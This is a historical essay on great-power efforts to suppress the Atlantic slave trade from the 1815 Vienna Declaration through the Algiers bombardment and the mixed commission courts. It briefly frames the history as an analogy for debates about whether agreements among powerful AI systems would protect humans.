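# Great-power action against the slave trade, 1815–1890, as protection for Africans and as justification for conquest

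## The European powers, the slave trade and the people outside the system

In the nineteenth century the governments of Europe, led by Britain, tried to end the shipping of enslaved people out of Africa. Eight powers signed a statement of principle against the trade at the Congress of Vienna in February 1815. By 1890, when the powers agreed the Brussels Act, that principle had become an argument for European rule in Africa. Between those dates British warships stopped slave ships, courts declared the people aboard free, and diplomats signed treaties with governments on several continents. This use of diplomacy, courts and naval force to stop the slave trade of other countries is usually called suppression. Its declared purpose was to protect Africans, but no African took part in making the 1815 declaration. The case is also relevant to a current debate about AI, in which some writers use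 European expansion to ask whether rules among powerful AI systems would protect humans.

### The Concert of Europe

The Congress of Vienna, which sat from September 1814 to June 1815, redrew the map of Europe after the wars against Napoleon. In November 1815 the four main victors, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, signed the Quadruple Alliance. Yves Bruley explains in the online encyclopedia EHNE that Article 6 of the treaty provided for meetings of sovereigns or ministers at set times, to look after the powers' common interests and the peace of Europe. The four admitted France at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818. The five great powers then settled common questions by consultation and conference, a practice known as the Concert of Europe.

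The Concert of Europe was more a habit of meeting than an institution. The regular congresses stopped after 1822, partly because Britain objected on principle to armed intervention in the affairs of independent countries, though British governments did not always apply that principle in Africa. The powers still met in crises, such as the one over Belgium in 1830. Defence in Depth's *The Concert of Europe* (2014) counts 26 meetings from Aix-la-Chapelle onwards.

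Action on the slave trade involved more than the five great powers. *Vienna and the abolition of the slave trade*, on OUPblog, lists the signatories of 1815 as Austria, Britain, Prussia, Russia, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and France. All but France had been leading members of the coalition against Napoleon. Portugal and Spain had much to lose from a ban because ships under their flags still carried large numbers of captives.

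No African ruler was among them. The Concert existed to keep the peace between European armies, which would be enough to explain this, but European lawyers had a further reason. *International Law, Consular Law, Colonial Law* describes a doctrine in which formal law between states had developed among Christian peoples and applied only partly and vaguely to others, who had not helped to make it. Natural law, a set of moral principles that supposedly bound everyone, still covered Africans. Europeans could therefore have a duty toward Africans who held no right that a European congress had to consider.

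Part of Europe was also outside the system, since the Ottoman Empire, which ruled much of the south-east, took no part in the congress. Zollmann (2018), in *African International Legal Histories*, recounts the debate later in the century over whether Ethiopia could enter the "family of nations". Zollmann also points to much older international relations in which Africans took part, between Ethiopia and Arabia across the Red Sea and along the Swahili Coast. The rulers whom the Concert left out had experience of diplomacy, and many of those on the Atlantic coast had dealt with Europeans for centuries, mostly about slaves.

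### The Atlantic trade around 1815

The slave trade is the capture, sale and transport of people as slaves; slavery is the holding of them. According to the research database SlaveVoyages, in *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, ships took about 12.5 million people out of Africa on the Atlantic route between 1501 and 1866. Nearly 1.9 million of them left in the quarter-century from 1801 to 1825, or around 75,000 a year. The database sorts captives by the flag of the ship that carried them:

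| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal / Brazil | 673,167 | 1,160,601 | 1,299,969 |
| Great Britain | 748,612 | 283,959 | 0 |
| France | 433,061 | 135,815 | 68,074 |
| Spain / Uruguay | 6,415 | 168,087 | 400,728 |
| United States | 67,443 | 109,545 | 1,850 |
| Netherlands | 40,773 | 2,669 | 357 |
| Denmark / Baltic | 39,199 | 16,316 | 0 |
| All flags | 2,008,670 | 1,876,992 | 1,770,978 |

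At the end of the eighteenth century Britain carried more enslaved Africans than any other country, and fifty years later it had left the trade. The total number carried hardly changed, because Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships took over most of what Britain and other countries had given up.

SlaveVoyages figures give Britain a narrow lead in the slave trade from 1651 to 1800, with about 38% of the traffic to about 36% for Portugal and Brazil. They don't support the older estimate, repeated in McGregor's *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865* (2019), that British ships carried more captives between 1650 and 1807 than those of all other nations combined. Over the whole life of the trade, ships under the Portuguese flag carried by far the most captives. The historian David Eltis writes in his book *Atlantic Cataclysm*, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name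 (2025), that the Portuguese and Spanish created the system and were the last to give it up.

A ship's flag is also a poor guide to who ran the trade. Most traders who flew Portuguese colours in the South Atlantic worked from Brazilian ports, because the winds and currents there favoured a direct run to Angola and back (Eltis 2007, *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*). Brazil was also by far the largest buyer. SlaveVoyages estimates, reprinted by Brilliant Maps, show that 1.13 million captives left for Brazil between 1801 and 1825, compared with 286,000 for Spanish America. By 1850 nearly all captives went to Brazil or Cuba, to grow coffee and sugar. Cotton planters in the United States bought almost no one from Africa by then, because the country's enslaved population was growing without imports.

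The crossing took a little over two months on average. Crews packed about two captives to each ton of the ship, kept them naked, and chained the men for long periods. About a quarter of the captives were children. Some 210,000 of the people who embarked between 1801 and 1825 never landed.

Eltis and Richardson (2022), in *Overview of the slave trade out of Africa*, estimate that between the end of the Roman Empire and 1900 about as many captives left Africa by the Atlantic as by all other routes combined, across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, though the evidence for the other routes is weaker.

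### Sellers, rulers and captives

Europeans bought captives on the African coast because they could seldom capture people themselves. African resistance and tropical disease kept them from controlling much territory outside western Angola. They dealt with coastal merchants such as the Vili, north of the Congo, and the Efik in the Bight of Biafra. Suppliers such as the kingdom of Dahomey and the Aro trading network provided captives to the coastal merchants. Eltis writes that all these groups had strict ideas about whom one could enslave, which depended on things like sex, crime and the treatment of prisoners of war.

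Eltis (2024) goes further in *Africa, Africans, and the Slave Trade*. He argues that African and European merchants traded as equals for 350 years, and that Europeans generally accepted African rules about enslavement because trade broke down when they did not. His database of African sellers, which is strongest for the nineteenth century, includes some large dealers, but the great majority sold five captives or fewer. In most places the ruler's role was to keep the market secure.

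Africans and Europeans seem to have bargained as equals, but the word is rather generous for some of what happened around the bargaining. Thomas Clarkson (1808), in his *History of the Abolition of the Slave-trade*, describes one case from depositions he obtained in Bristol. In 1767 several British captains in the Old Calabar river, in the Bight of Biafra, invited the leading men of Old Town aboard to settle a quarrel with the rival New Town. The crews seized or shot their guests, and New Town men who had planned the attack with the captains killed many of those who swam for shore. Old Town lost three hundred people. The captains shipped two brothers of its principal man to the West Indies and sold them. Even this ambush depended on African partners. Clarkson was a campaigner looking for this kind of case, but he had witnesses to support his account.

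So it makes little sense to ask what "Africans" wanted in 1815. A ruler who protected a slave market and a farmer with one prisoner to sell had the opposite interest in a ban from the prisoner. Eltis argues that few people south of the Sahara thought of the whole continent as a community whose members one should not enslave, whereas Europeans had long since stopped enslaving each other. The captives' view is the easiest to establish. There was a major rebellion on roughly one voyage in ten, and the cost of guarding against revolt kept the trade smaller than it would otherwise have been. None of these people, whether they were the buyers' partners or the trade's victims, were party to the European powers' agreements.

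### Britain's ban of 1807

William Wilberforce brought his first bill against the slave trade to the House of Commons in 1791, and it was easily defeated. Over the next sixteen years the abolitionists, including former slaves, campaigned with petitions, pamphlets and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. The politician Charles James Fox made one of the better arguments. He asked the Commons to imagine that a Bristol ship called in revolutionary France and the democrats there sold it the aristocrats, to be slaves in Jamaica. Members who found the idea monstrous had to explain why buying Africans was different.

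War with France helped bring about abolition in Britain. In 1806 Parliament stopped British subjects from trading in slaves with France and its allies, which supporters could present as a blow to the enemy, and in 1807 it extended the ban to the whole British slave trade. Denmark's ban had already taken effect in 1802, and the United States followed in 1808.

The Act of 25 March 1807, reproduced in *Legislation on the slave trade* (pdavis.nl), made the trade unlawful for British subjects and residents from 1 May that year. Anyone who illegally bought or sold people owed £100 per person, half to the Crown and half to whoever brought the case. The Crown also took the ship involved. Insurers of a slaving voyage owed £100 plus three times the premium. Ships that had cleared port by 1 May could still land their captives in the West Indies until 1 March 1808.

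Under Section VII, judges were to treat the people found on board as slaves and property for the purposes of the court case, as before. The court then forfeited them to the King, which ended every other claim to own them, and nobody could sell them again. But the King's officers could enlist them in the army or navy, or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years, adults included. The law treated enlisted men as volunteers. Captors could earn up to £40 for a man, £30 for a woman and £10 for a child taken as prize of war and delivered in good health. The rate was half that when the navy made a seizure at sea for breach of the Act.

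The Act did not touch slavery in the colonies, a deliberate choice the abolitionists had made with Clarkson present. On 7 June 1787, ten of the twelve members of their London committee discussed whether to attack the trade, slavery or both. They thought attacking both would be too much and that "by doing this we might lose all". They also thought that aiming at either would eventually achieve the other, because planters who could buy no more Africans would have to treat the ones they had better, and planters who treated them better would need no more.

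The committee chose to attack the slave trade rather than slavery itself mainly because of law and enforcement. Parliament had an undisputed right to regulate commerce, but its power over the colonies' internal affairs was doubtful. It could enforce a trade ban with warships and customs houses, but it had no way to police a plantation in the middle of Jamaica. Attacking the trade also protected the committee from the charge that it was meddling with planters' property or freeing people whom slavery had supposedly made unfit for freedom. Ending slavery gradually also might not stop the trade, because new plantations could keep opening.

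In 1808, a year after Parliament banned the trade, Clarkson was sure that the campaign would have failed if it had attacked slavery itself. He may well have been right about Parliament. But the people already enslaved suffered for this choice. Parliament did not vote to free them until 1833, when it emancipated about 750,000 people and paid their owners £20 million. The choice also influenced policy abroad for decades. Most international agreements before 1890 banned the trade but not slavery, so a government could condemn the trade while still profiting from slavery.

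A ban by one country had two weaknesses, as the legal scholar Jenny Martinez explains in Boston Review. Slave merchants could switch to a French, Spanish or Portuguese flag, and British planters went without new labourers while their rivals in the French colonies kept buying slaves. During the war, British captains could use the laws of war to stop many foreign slave ships, but they would lose that power in peacetime. From 1814, the British government therefore had both moral and commercial reasons to want all other countries bound by the same ban.

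### "Civilised nations"

In the 1815 declaration the powers appealed to public feeling in "all civilised nations" against the slave trade. Nineteenth-century lawyers used this phrase for the states they treated as full members of international society. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody ever codified the test for membership; in practice Europeans measured others against the forms of government then usual in Europe. They used the standard both to decide who could join and to justify colonial rule over those who could not.

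Lord Palmerston, who became foreign secretary in 1830 and directed much of Britain's campaign over the following decades, ranked nations by degree on what McGregor calls a "scale of civilisation". He separated barbarous nations from civilised ones by race, education and "acts of civilised life", and civilised nations from advanced ones by economic and military power, achievements and national "character". He pressed every government to give up the slave trade, but how hard he pressed and what means he used depended on where he placed its nation on the scale.

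Two beliefs led Europeans from claiming a higher rank to claiming a duty. They held that their morality was universal, so it applied even to people who had never agreed to it, and that they understood it better than others did. If both were true, leaving an African society alone meant leaving its victims without help, and the civilised had a duty to "civilise" it, at first through trade and missions and later through government. The slave trade suited this argument unusually well because the victims were real and their suffering was beyond dispute. By this reasoning, a ruler who went on selling captives showed that he was unfit to rule.

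Britain was the biggest carrier in the Atlantic slave trade until shortly before 1807, yet nobody in Europe thought this justified foreign rule over Britain. Within a generation, Europeans came to see the trade, which they had pursued for three centuries, as a mark of barbarism, above all when Africans pursued it. Contemporaries rarely dwelt on this inconsistency.

### Three questions

The European powers wrote the 1815 rule against the slave trade. Britain later signed treaties with African rulers as well, but a ruler's signature could mean anything from a negotiated bargain to submission under the guns of a warship.

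It matters just as much who could invoke the principle against the slave trade. People can benefit from a rule they cannot invoke themselves if someone else invokes it for them. A captive on a slave ship depended on a naval officer who had orders and the prospect of a bounty. It is a separate question whether an African ruler, or a freed captive with a complaint against his liberators, could ever invoke the same principle.

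The Act of 1807 already allowed its enforcers to bind the people it protected to up to fourteen years of labour, even though it gave Britain no authority on African soil.

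## The Vienna Declaration of 1815 and what it left undecided

### Five more years for France

Peace in 1814 threatened to revive the French slave trade. British warships had largely stopped it during the war, and British forces had occupied most of the French colonies. Once France recovered the colonies, their planters would want slaves. At the start of May, the House of Commons warned the Crown in an address that peace without a general ban on the trade would open the sea to "swarms of piratical adventurers" (quoted in Toyoda, *Influence of Public Opinion on International Law in the Nineteenth Century*). William Wilberforce wanted the government to threaten France with the loss of its colonies unless it gave up the trade completely and at once.

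Viscount Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, got much less. He had opposed abolition in the Commons and came to the cause late. In an additional article to the Treaty of Paris of 30 May 1814, France promised to join Britain at the coming congress in persuading "all the powers of Christendom" to decree an end to the trade, but French ships could keep trading slaves for another five years. *The Slave Trade Question in European Diplomacy* (Hurst, 1966), a master's thesis drawn largely from published state papers, explains that France wanted the delay because it expected to reconquer Haiti, where enslaved people had freed themselves and driven out the French, and needed time to import new slaves there.

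Tsar Alexander I of Russia had wanted the treaty to abolish the slave trade immediately. When he visited England that summer, he complained to Wilberforce that Castlereagh had not backed him: "What could be done, when your own ambassador gave way?"

The British public objected to the article, which, as OUPblog points out, was a step back from the navy's wartime action against French slavers. A London magazine counted some 300 petitions with nearly a million signatures, in a country of about twelve million people. Even if that count was too high, ministers could not ignore the petitions. Castlereagh told his ambassador in Madrid that the nation was "bent upon this object" and that the government had to base its policy on it.

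### Money, islands and sugar

Britain easily won over Austria, Prussia and Russia because they had no slave trade to lose and hoped for British help with other business at the congress. The Dutch had abolished their trade in June 1814, partly in the hope that Britain would return their colonies. Britain still had to persuade France, Spain and Portugal.

Britain offered Spain about £800,000, the rest of that year's war subsidy, to end its slave trade within five years and keep it south of the equator in the meantime. The Spanish foreign minister, the Duke of San Carlos, had already argued against rapid abolition. He said that when Britain banned the trade, its colonies had twenty black people for every white one, while in the Spanish colonies the numbers were about equal. He was implying that British planters had bought their slaves before their government turned against the trade. Spain also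 feared that immediate abolition would drive its remaining loyal colonies to revolt. It offered to end the trade after eight years, and Britain did not pay.

Thomas Clarkson reported that the French might give up the slave trade at once in return for a colony. Castlereagh had heard nothing of the kind from the French king or his foreign minister, Talleyrand, and he suspected Clarkson of trying to manoeuvre Britain into making an offer. The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, blamed Talleyrand for the idea but decided to offer money or an island, preferably Trinidad, because he feared the reaction at home if he did not. Castlereagh made the offer on 8 October 1814, and Talleyrand ignored it. Castlereagh complained to Liverpool that everyone now expected him to buy concessions "at almost any price", and that he would have got further by ordinary persuasion. In February 1815 he tried again, offering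 to pay Napoleon's brother-in-law Murat to give up the throne of Naples, which the French royal family wanted for their Bourbon relations, if France would abolish the trade immediately. Talleyrand recommended the bargain to his king as a way to profit from "the mania of the English".

Castlereagh also proposed, as a threat, that the powers bar the produce of any colony that kept importing slaves from European markets, but they never did so. Webster, in *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, a handbook he wrote for the Foreign Office in 1918, singles this out as an early case of great powers seriously considering economic sanctions in peacetime.

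The powers first had to settle who could take part in these talks. In December the Portuguese delegate, Count Palmella, argued that only states with sugar colonies should sit on a commission about the slave trade, and the Spanish delegate agreed. This would have excluded Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose votes Castlereagh was counting on. The dispute stopped the talks for a month. Castlereagh prevailed in January, and all eight powers that had signed the Treaty of Paris took part as equals.

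Portugal then settled separately with Britain in a treaty of 22 January 1815, printed in The Gazette. Portugal's ruler spoke only of "a gradual Abolition" but gave up the slave trade north of the equator at once. In return, Britain paid £300,000 in compensation, cancelled most of a £600,000 loan and released Portugal from a commercial treaty that had favoured British merchants. The Portuguese slave trade south of the equator, including direct voyages between Brazil and Angola, remained legal.

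Webster thinks that the force of British public opinion rather hurt the cause, because continental governments put it down to self-interest. Their suspicion was understandable, since Britain had banned the trade for its own planters and now wanted to ban it for their competitors. In 1814 British merchants had argued that a France with both its colonies and its slave trade would damage Britain's colonies. By 1819 British West Indian planters, who had fought abolition for decades, were enthusiastically supporting it abroad. But a government that cared only about its sugar planters would hardly have offered Trinidad to France. Hurst concludes that the cabinet acted because of abolitionist pressure rather than conviction, which fits the evidence better than a purely humanitarian or purely commercial motive. Britain's motive made little difference to the French, since the demand came from the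 country that had just defeated them.

### The text of 8 February

The eight powers signed their declaration on 8 February 1815 and annexed it to the congress's Final Act in June. The French text, which culture.fr reprints as *Déclaration des huit Cours, relative à l’abolition universelle de la traite* (2014), fills little more than a page, and more than half is preamble. The delegates wrote that just and enlightened men of all times had thought the trade repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality. This was untrue, as most European governments had protected the trade for centuries and some of the signatories still did. The delegates then offered a sort of excuse, that the circumstances in which the trade began and the difficulty of stopping it suddenly had to some extent obscured how odious it was to continue it. But now, they wrote, the public in all civilised countries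 was calling for its suppression as soon as possible.

The delegates then declared "in the face of Europe" that they considered universal abolition especially worthy of their attention and sincerely wished to help bring it about as quickly and effectively as possible, by every means at their disposal. They wrote that the trade had long "desolated Africa, degraded Europe and afflicted humanity".

The sovereigns then added reservations. They would pursue their aim only with due regard for the interests, the habits and "even the prejudices" of their subjects. The declaration therefore did not prejudge when each power should end its own trade, and it left a common date to negotiation. France, Spain and Portugal would not have signed without these reservations. Castlereagh did secure one clause that strengthened the commitment: the powers would not consider their mutual engagement fulfilled until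 their joint efforts had completely succeeded. A government therefore could not claim to have met its obligation just by banning its own trade.

The declaration made allowance only for the habits and prejudices of the signatories' own subjects. A merchant in Nantes or Lisbon could expect to be given time to find another business. African dealers and rulers also had interests and habits tied to the trade, as the many small sellers in Eltis's records show, but the powers made no allowance for them. The consideration for their own subjects was the only limit the powers put on the "means at their disposal".

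At the end, the delegates undertook to make the declaration known to Europe and "all the civilised nations of the earth", and hoped that other governments would support it. Africans, whom the declaration concerned, were not among those to be informed. According to the Max Planck Institute Luxembourg's summary of *Le droit international antiesclavagiste des « nations civilisées » 1815-1945*, a book by the legal historian Michel Erpelding, the notion of "civilised nations" first appeared in international law in this declaration.

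The Vienna Declaration did not specify who could stop a slave ship, what court would try it, what penalty its owner would face or where the people on board would go, and it did not mention slavery itself.

### Was it law?

In March 1816 the *Queen Charlotte*, a British cruiser, captured a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, off West Africa, and the admiralty court in Freetown condemned it. The owners appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London. In December 1817 Sir William Scott agreed that the ship had been slaving but returned it to them. He held that no state could search another's ships in peacetime unless a treaty allowed it, and that the powers at Vienna had condemned the slave trade without abolishing it. A broader reading of the declaration would have greatly benefited Scott's own government, so his judgment is good evidence of how little the declaration could do by itself.

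Writers on international law disagreed for much longer. The American diplomat Henry Wheaton wrote in 1836 that, whatever moralists thought of the trade, jurists had to judge it by the usages and general assent of nations, and that by this test it was legal. The passage was still in his textbook thirty years later. His government was resisting British demands to search American ships, which may have made it easier for him to reach this conclusion. In Germany, August Wilhelm Heffter wrote in 1844 that a state committed a crime against general human law if it traded in slaves on the high seas. Toyoda, who compares the two, remarks that slave traders in the Atlantic ignored Heffter.

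In 1934 the French jurist Georges Scelle made the largest claim for the declaration, that it began a new international public order. Rules of public order bind everyone, and parties cannot set them aside by private agreement. If Scelle was right, a state that allowed the slave trade from 1815 on was breaking a rule that bound it even if it had never promised to stop. Erpelding reads the declaration more narrowly. In his view, the powers committed themselves to the goal of ending the trade and to negotiating how to reach it, but left slavery itself legal.

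Erpelding's reading fits the text much better than Scelle's. A rule that each government may apply when it thinks best, taking its subjects' prejudices into account, is not a rule of public order in any ordinary sense. Scelle was also writing after a century of further treaties and the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926, which made it easy to read later developments back into the declaration. Still, the declaration was more than mere sentiment. The delegates stated that their courts had authorised them, and they described the result as a mutual engagement between sovereigns. This contradicts Toyoda's view that it was a personal commitment by the men who signed it, to which their governments had not officially agreed.

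The duty to negotiate also had some practical effect. In December 1817 Castlereagh invoked the annex to the Final Act when he called the ambassadors of Austria, France, Prussia and Russia to a conference in London. The declaration gave him a standing reason to raise the subject, though no right to stop a French ship. British ministers raised it at every opportunity over the next five years.

### How France abolished the trade, several times

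Napoleon did more for immediate abolition than the congress had. He escaped from Elba, entered Paris on 20 March 1815 and nine days later decreed the end of the French slave trade, hoping to win over Britain. The cartoonist George Cruikshank drew him as a Methodist preacher lecturing his disgruntled soldiers on humanity. Many British abolitionists were delighted, which embarrassed the cabinet.

After Waterloo, Castlereagh argued that Napoleon's decree still bound France because Louis XVIII had promised the same thing in exile. Talleyrand answered that all of Napoleon's decrees were void, but he conceded that the king had abolished the trade. In the additional article to the peace treaty of 20 November 1815, printed in The Gazette, both governments declared that they had already "prohibited without restriction" any part in the trade by their colonies and subjects. This contradicts Hurst, who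 writes that the treaty merely repeated the old five-year delay.

The question of 1814 was settled on paper, but France had no matching law until January 1817, when a royal ordinance banned the import of slaves into French colonies. French merchants in Senegal and on the nearby island of Gorée kept exporting slaves, with help from some French officials there. When Castlereagh protested, the ministers in Paris explained, with some embarrassment, that the ordinance covered only imports. In April 1818 the French parliament banned French subjects and ships from the trade altogether, and a French squadron went out to patrol the African coast. Even so, of the 126 slave ships that left the Bonny river region, in what is now Nigeria, between November 1820 and July 1821, 86 flew the French flag. Some of these were Spanish ships using the French flag because it was safer after Spain's own ban came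 into force in 1820.

### Aix-la-Chapelle and Verona

By 1818 Portugal was the only maritime state in Europe that had neither banned the trade nor set a date for doing so. The powers lacked a way to enforce the bans. Castlereagh wanted them to let one another's warships search merchant ships suspected of slaving, as Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands had just agreed to do in separate treaties with Britain. When the French ambassador said at the London conference that nothing could be done without Portugal, Castlereagh invited Portugal, but the powers still did nothing.

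Castlereagh tried again to secure a mutual right of search at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in October 1818. Since Britain had by far the largest navy, this would mostly have meant British officers boarding other countries' ships. The Duke of Richelieu, the French premier, said that his country could not accept it just as the allied army of occupation was leaving, because the French would see it as a concession made in return for the evacuation. Tsar Alexander also rejected it. He proposed instead that the powers declare the slave trade piracy and set up a neutral institution to suppress it, with an international fleet, a court, a governing council from all civilised states and a headquarters on the African coast.

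Austria and Prussia supported the tsar. Castlereagh objected that the scheme would have to wait until Portugal gave up the trade, that its fleet would answer to no government and that the United States would refuse to join. These were fair points, but Hurst suspects the real objection was that a neutral fleet would have weakened Britain's near-monopoly of sea power. Britain wanted its own navy to do the work, but the other powers did not trust the British navy with it. Alexander's plan was probably unworkable in 1818, though it was the only proposal that did not depend on one country's goodwill. It would have put an international court and fleet on the African coast with no African on the council. The five powers instead sent the king of Portugal a letter urging him to end the trade, and he ignored it.

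At Verona in 1822, Britain sought stronger measures but achieved even less than before. The Duke of Wellington went in place of Castlereagh, who had killed himself that August. Wellington proposed treating slave trading as piracy and boycotting Brazilian sugar. The Austrian, Prussian and Russian delegates did not take the boycott seriously. Brazilian sugar cost less than British sugar, and it reached Europe in British ships, which Britain could regulate on its own.

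The French reply came from the writer Chateaubriand, then ambassador in London, whose father had made a fortune in the slave trade. He said that France abhorred the trade, but he accused Britain of wanting to attack other countries' navies with impunity and to replace their colonial produce with its own. He added that British planters had had twenty years to prepare for the end of the trade, while everyone else had had almost no time. The French premier, Villèle, had already told Wellington that the French public saw every attempt to enforce abolition as a national disgrace. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, could safely support the piracy clause because he knew that France would never accept it. The powers condemned the trade once more, but they called their text a "resolution" because "declaration" seemed to give the subject too much dignity.

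### Algiers, 1816

None of the powers would have used force against France over the slave trade, though Britain and the Netherlands had meanwhile used it against Algiers over the enslavement of Europeans.

Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli, which Europeans called the Barbary states, belonged to the Ottoman Empire but ran most of their own foreign affairs. Their corsairs, privateers licensed by their rulers, captured European ships and held the people aboard for ransom or forced labour. Christian orders such as the Knights of Malta did much the same to Muslim shipping. *Of Knights and Pirates* (de Lange 2024) recounts that European governments had signed treaties with the three states since 1622, and that most Mediterranean powers had long dealt with them by treaty and tribute. In 1737 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek called them organised states, with which his own country was "now at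 peace, now at war", as with any other nation. Being treated as states gave them a better legal position than most African rulers would have later in the nineteenth century.

The great powers kept the corsairs off the agenda at Vienna. Metternich did so against the wishes of his emperor, because he feared that an attack on them would weaken the Ottomans and help Russia. Castlereagh cited Britain's old treaties. But Sir Sidney Smith, a British vice-admiral without a command, had come to Vienna to campaign for what he called the Knights Liberators of the Slaves in Africa. On 29 December 1814 he held a charity "picnic" for the order, and the Austrian emperor, the tsar and the kings of Prussia and Denmark came. Smith was raising money for Christian captives, though one guest later remembered the cause as something to do with black slaves.

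The confusion is understandable, because Smith presented his campaign as the next step after the abolition of the slave trade. He found it remarkable that Europe worried about the Atlantic trade but ignored the Christians enslaved in North Africa. He also thought it repugnant for "civilised peoples" to pay tribute to "robber chiefs". He wanted an international fleet, preferably under his own command, to keep the three states in order by threats and force. De Lange points out that this denied their rulers the standing that two centuries of treaties had given them. The rulers would be safe only if they governed in a way Europeans found civilised and useful to commerce.

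The British government disowned Smith, but it soon made the same connection. In May 1816 Castlereagh told his ambassador in St Petersburg to combine the slave trade and the Barbary corsairs in a single proposal for an alliance with Russia. He hoped that governments indifferent to the sale of Africans would join to protect their own subjects. De Graaf, de Haan and Vick (2019) trace the conferences of ambassadors in London to Castlereagh's efforts to make abolition international. The conferences later took up the corsairs too.

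In the spring of 1816, Lord Exmouth, the British admiral in the Mediterranean, went to the three states to negotiate over their captives. On 27 August he returned to Algiers with a British and Dutch fleet and bombarded the city and its harbour. The National Maritime Museum's *Het Bombardement der Stad Algiers door het Vereenigd Engelsch en Nederlandsch Eskader*, a catalogue entry for a print of the attack, records that the dey, the ruler of Algiers, then freed around 3,000 slaves and signed a treaty against enslaving Europeans. The practice did not stop completely.

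The attack was also convenient for Britain. King's Collections' *The bombardment of Algiers* notes that Britain had relied on the Barbary states to supply Gibraltar and its Mediterranean fleet during the war, but no longer needed them. Slavery was still legal in Britain's colonies. The dey's promise covered Christians only, so it did nothing for the Africans whom traders brought north across the Sahara.

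The Vienna declaration was not the legal basis for the action against Algiers, since it concerned a different trade and different victims. The powers used the same argument in both cases, that slavery was an offence against civilisation, but applied it very differently. They gave France years to end its trade, out of regard for the habits and prejudices of its subjects, and Chateaubriand could refuse them in 1822 without any risk that Nantes would be attacked. The dey of Algiers, whose predecessors had signed treaties with England since 1622, got a few months of negotiation before his city was bombarded. De Lange's next chapter, *Opening Fire*, treats the attack as the start of a joint European effort to control the Mediterranean, which Britain, Russia and France later led. France invaded Algiers in 1830 and stayed, citing the suppression of piracy as one justification for the war.

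## Searches at sea and the mixed courts

### Why Britain needed treaties

Until 1815 the British navy could stop foreign slave ships under the laws of war, which allowed each side to board neutral merchant ships, check their papers and look for goods bound for the enemy. If an officer found any, a prize court in his own country decided whether he could keep the ship. British judges stretched this procedure to cover slaves. In 1810 the appeal court in London ruled on the *Amedie*, an American ship that the navy had caught on its way to Cuba with 105 captives. The judges presumed that the slave trade was unlawful because Parliament had condemned it, so an owner who wanted his ship back had to prove that his own country allowed the trade. The *Amedie*'s owner could not, since the United States had banned it. In 1813 Sir William Scott explained that the judges of 1810 had not meant to act as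 "legislators for the whole world", and he returned the *Diana* to its Swedish owner, who had proved that Sweden allowed the trade.

In December 1817, Scott ruled in *Le Louis* that Britain had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without a treaty. He reasoned that all states were equal and had an equal right to sail the open sea undisturbed. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, argues that this apparent change of heart was the same approach applied to a new situation, because the right to search had come from the war and had ended with it.

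The one exception was for pirates, whom anyone could seize because they were at war with everyone. The captors of *Le Louis* argued that slavers were pirates too. Scott disagreed, because slavers did not attack the shipping of every nation and they traded with the consent of the governments on the African coast, which he called "those barbarous communities". A British court thus gave some weight to the consent of African rulers, in this case to the slave trader's benefit.

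Scott admitted that Britain could hardly end the trade unless every maritime state agreed, but said this difficulty did not make illegal measures legal. The government had expected the ruling. Its legal adviser had warned in 1816 that the right to search had ended, and Britain had already signed two of the treaties it needed before the judgment.

### What the treaties allowed

Portugal signed a treaty with Britain in July 1817, Spain in September and the Netherlands in May 1818, each agreeing to a mutual right of search. Officers could detain a ship they found slaving and take it before a mixed commission, a court with judges from both countries. Brito calls this combination of visit, capture and trial the "triple formula". Britain paid Spain £400,000. It also agreed to pay Portugal, with interest, the £300,000 it had promised in 1815 but had apparently never paid.

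Spain gave up the slave trade north of the equator at once and everywhere else from May 1820. Portugal's trade remained legal south of the equator. The mixed courts opened in 1819 at Freetown in the British colony of Sierra Leone, at Havana, at Rio de Janeiro and in Suriname. Brazil, which became independent of Portugal in 1822, took over the Portuguese terms. In 1826 it signed its own treaty in return for British recognition.

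British ships made the vast majority of captures, so a government that accepted the formula was in practice giving Britain part of its own authority over its citizens and their property. France and the United States, which both had navies and recent quarrels with Britain, refused.

### From capture to verdict

To search a Brazilian ship north of the equator in the late 1820s, the captain of a British cruiser had to carry special instructions issued under the treaty and have reasonable grounds to suspect that there were slaves on board. He sent across an officer of suitable rank, who was supposed to search "in the most mild manner". Commander Henry Matson, who made such searches, told Parliament that on one ship where smallpox had broken out, the crew had thrown the sick into one part of the hold, in a heap so tangled that he could hardly tell one person's limbs from another's.

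If the officer found captives, the captain put a junior officer and a small crew aboard to sail the ship to the nearest court, usually the one at Freetown. He might also send his surgeon, or land the sickest captives at the nearest port. Some people nearly always died on this second voyage or while waiting for the verdict. Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, cites the Freetown returns for Portuguese ships in the second half of 1838, which list deaths on all ten ships, ranging from two to thirty-one per ship.

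The captives normally stayed on board during the trial. At Freetown the judges often persuaded the governor to let the captives land. The authorities in Havana and Rio usually refused, because they thought freed Africans would unsettle the slaves on shore. Britain eventually moored two old warships, the *Romney* at Havana and the *Crescent* at Rio, to serve as hospitals and prisons.

The treaties normally allowed twenty days for a case, but some took months. The captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture. The court's registrar asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions about the owner, the route, the capture and any missing papers, and recorded their answers. The two judges worked from these documents and rarely saw the witnesses. Agents for the captor and the shipowner argued the case.

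If the judges disagreed, the court drew lots between two arbitrators, one from each country, and the winner cast the deciding vote. This was seldom needed because the foreign judges were so often absent. Tropical disease killed many of the officials. Britain replaced its dead quickly and paid its judge at Freetown £3,000 a year, 50 percent more than the governor. According to the notes in Bethell (1966), *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, Brazil had nobody at Freetown for more than six of the eight years after July 1836. The Anglo-Brazilian court there decided 109 cases, 81 of them with only British judges. In the other 28, the two judges disagreed ten times, and each time the arbitrator voted with his own countryman, so the captives' freedom depended on the draw.

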